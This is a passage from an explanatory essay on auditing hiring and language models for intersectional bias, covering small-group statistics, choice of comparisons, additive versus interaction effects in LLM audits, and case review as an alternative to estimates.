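With ten people, the pooled estimate almost completely hides the problem. This is not an error in the method, because even if the model were 82 per cent accurate for everyone, about one in 47 groups of ten would score 50 per cent or less. An auditor with 360 such groups should therefore expect seven or eight of them. Ten results are too few to show whether these women's low score is due to chance or to a real fault in the model. But because the estimate moves towards what the separate disadvantages of race and gender predict, it hides the harm specific to Black women.

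Evans and colleagues advise checking whether the smallest groups all belong to one minority, because the method will give that minority the most conservative estimates. They also warn that finding no interaction neither proves nor disproves that people have distinctive intersectional experiences. An auditor should report the raw counts beside every pooled estimate, and should never approve a model for a small group based on the pooled estimate alone.

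Evidence from elsewhere can suggest whether borrowing from other groups is reasonable. Wang and colleagues trained models on some groups in Californian census data and tested them on Black women. For predicting public health insurance, training on a mixture of Black men and white women worked nearly as well as training on Black women. For predicting who had a long journey to work, the mixture worked less well than training on Black women, though the results were noisy. The researchers caution that two groups may share an attribute but little else, as gay men and gay women might.

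### Choosing identities and comparisons

An auditor can avoid tiny groups by using fewer attributes or broader categories, but may then miss the people the audit most needs to check. Wang and colleagues treat the choice of categories for evaluation separately from the choice for training. They trained models with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as one group, two groups or more than ten. The finest categories didn't always produce the smallest gaps, perhaps because models fit small groups badly. They still prefer fine categories for evaluation, reported with error bars and alongside results for the larger groups.

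They also show how much is missed by comparing only the best and worst groups. True positive rates of 10, 20 and 80 per cent give the same 70-point gap as rates of 10, 60 and 80 per cent, although the middle group is far better off in the second case. In one experiment, a correction method cut the largest gap between four groups defined by race and sex from 13.9 to 2.8 points. But the group with the fewest high earners still ranked about third out of four on average, well behind the group with the most.

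Comparing each group with the overall average has a different flaw: the largest group dominates the average, so small groups tend to look the most unusual. Wang and colleagues propose that evaluators choose pairs of groups for a specific reason, as sociologists do when they compare working-class women with working-class men. Evaluators who test only a few pairs also need fewer people in the sample.

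### Language models and invented people

Auditors of language models can partly avoid the shortage of data by inventing as many people as they like and asking the model about each one, but the results are then hard to interpret.

*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested how language models explain science problems to students from different backgrounds. It added gender, income, caste and disability in turn to the description of a student, and reported that the gaps grew by more than the sum of the separate effects. Gaps would also grow with each added attribute if the effects simply added together, so the conclusion depends on how well a study has calculated that sum.

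*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an audit can mistake two separate effects for an intersectional bias. Suppose a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. By Pythagoras, its ratings of a Muslim woman are then five points away from those of the reference person, further than either attribute alone would put them. Many audits would report this larger distance as an intersectional bias, although it comes only from adding the two effects.

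Rahul and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets with no interactions and tested 738 pairs of attributes in each. The usual rule, which flags a combination that fares worse than each of its parts, flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset. Their own method, which measures the distance from the additive prediction, flagged an average of 0.09. When they added interactions to the data, their method detected 84 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for the usual rule with a corrected significance test. With answers rounded to a questionnaire's scale, their method still produced at least one false positive in 20 per cent of datasets, and every published alternative they tried, including MAIHDA, did so in at least 73 per cent.

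They then asked 13 open language models about 10,000 invented Indian people. Only 3 per cent of the pairs showed an interaction, and the largest in every model was between gender identity and sexual orientation. Some combinations of caste and class were too rare in the main sample to test, so the researchers made matched descriptions that differed only in caste and class. They found an interaction in 12 of the 13 models. An auditor could test a hiring model similarly with invented applications, but the results would show how the model responds to descriptions, not how often real applicants lose a job because of those responses.

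With real people, the smallest groups can still make bias appear to grow when it hasn't. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) found that one language model's impact ratio on an anxiety task fell from about 0.83 for single attributes to below 0.72 for combinations of five. The fall may reflect real harm to poor older women with little education, but splitting people into more and smaller groups also lowers the lowest ratio by chance.

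### When to read the cases instead

Suppose nine Black women over 50 applied to the hiring firm, and its model rejected seven of them. If nobody else in the group applied, that figure has no sampling error because it covers every applicant in the group. It is still an uncertain guide to how the model would treat the next nine, and further analysis of the same nine decisions can't reduce that uncertainty much.

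Reviewers could read the nine applications and look for the cause of each rejection. They could also change one detail at a time and run the model again. If five of the rejections turned into interviews once the reviewers filled in an employment gap, the firm would know what to examine, whatever the true rejection rate. A single case can be enough to reveal a fault that is built into the system. Sasha Costanza-Chock's account of airport body scanners, for example, revealed one that affects other nonbinary travellers too.

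Interviews can reach people who are missing from the data, such as applicants who gave up halfway through an online form. They can also reveal how a mistake affected someone. Complaints can alert a firm to problems that nobody thought to measure, but they are a poor guide to how common a problem is, as the near-absence of complaints in New York City showed. Wang and colleagues note that research on intersectionality often relies on such qualitative methods.

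Case reviews have their own biases. Nine files will nearly always contain something odd, and a reviewer who expects discrimination may see it in any of them. The firm could mix the files with those of similar applicants from other groups, and hide each applicant's group and the model's decision until the reviewers have recorded their own judgement. Reviewers should also read all the files in a small group, or a random selection from a larger one, not just those of people who complained.

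To choose between the two kinds of evidence, an auditor can first calculate the smallest gap the data could reliably reveal. If even an intolerable gap would be too small to detect reliably, another estimate won't show whether one exists, and the auditor's time is better spent examining the cases.
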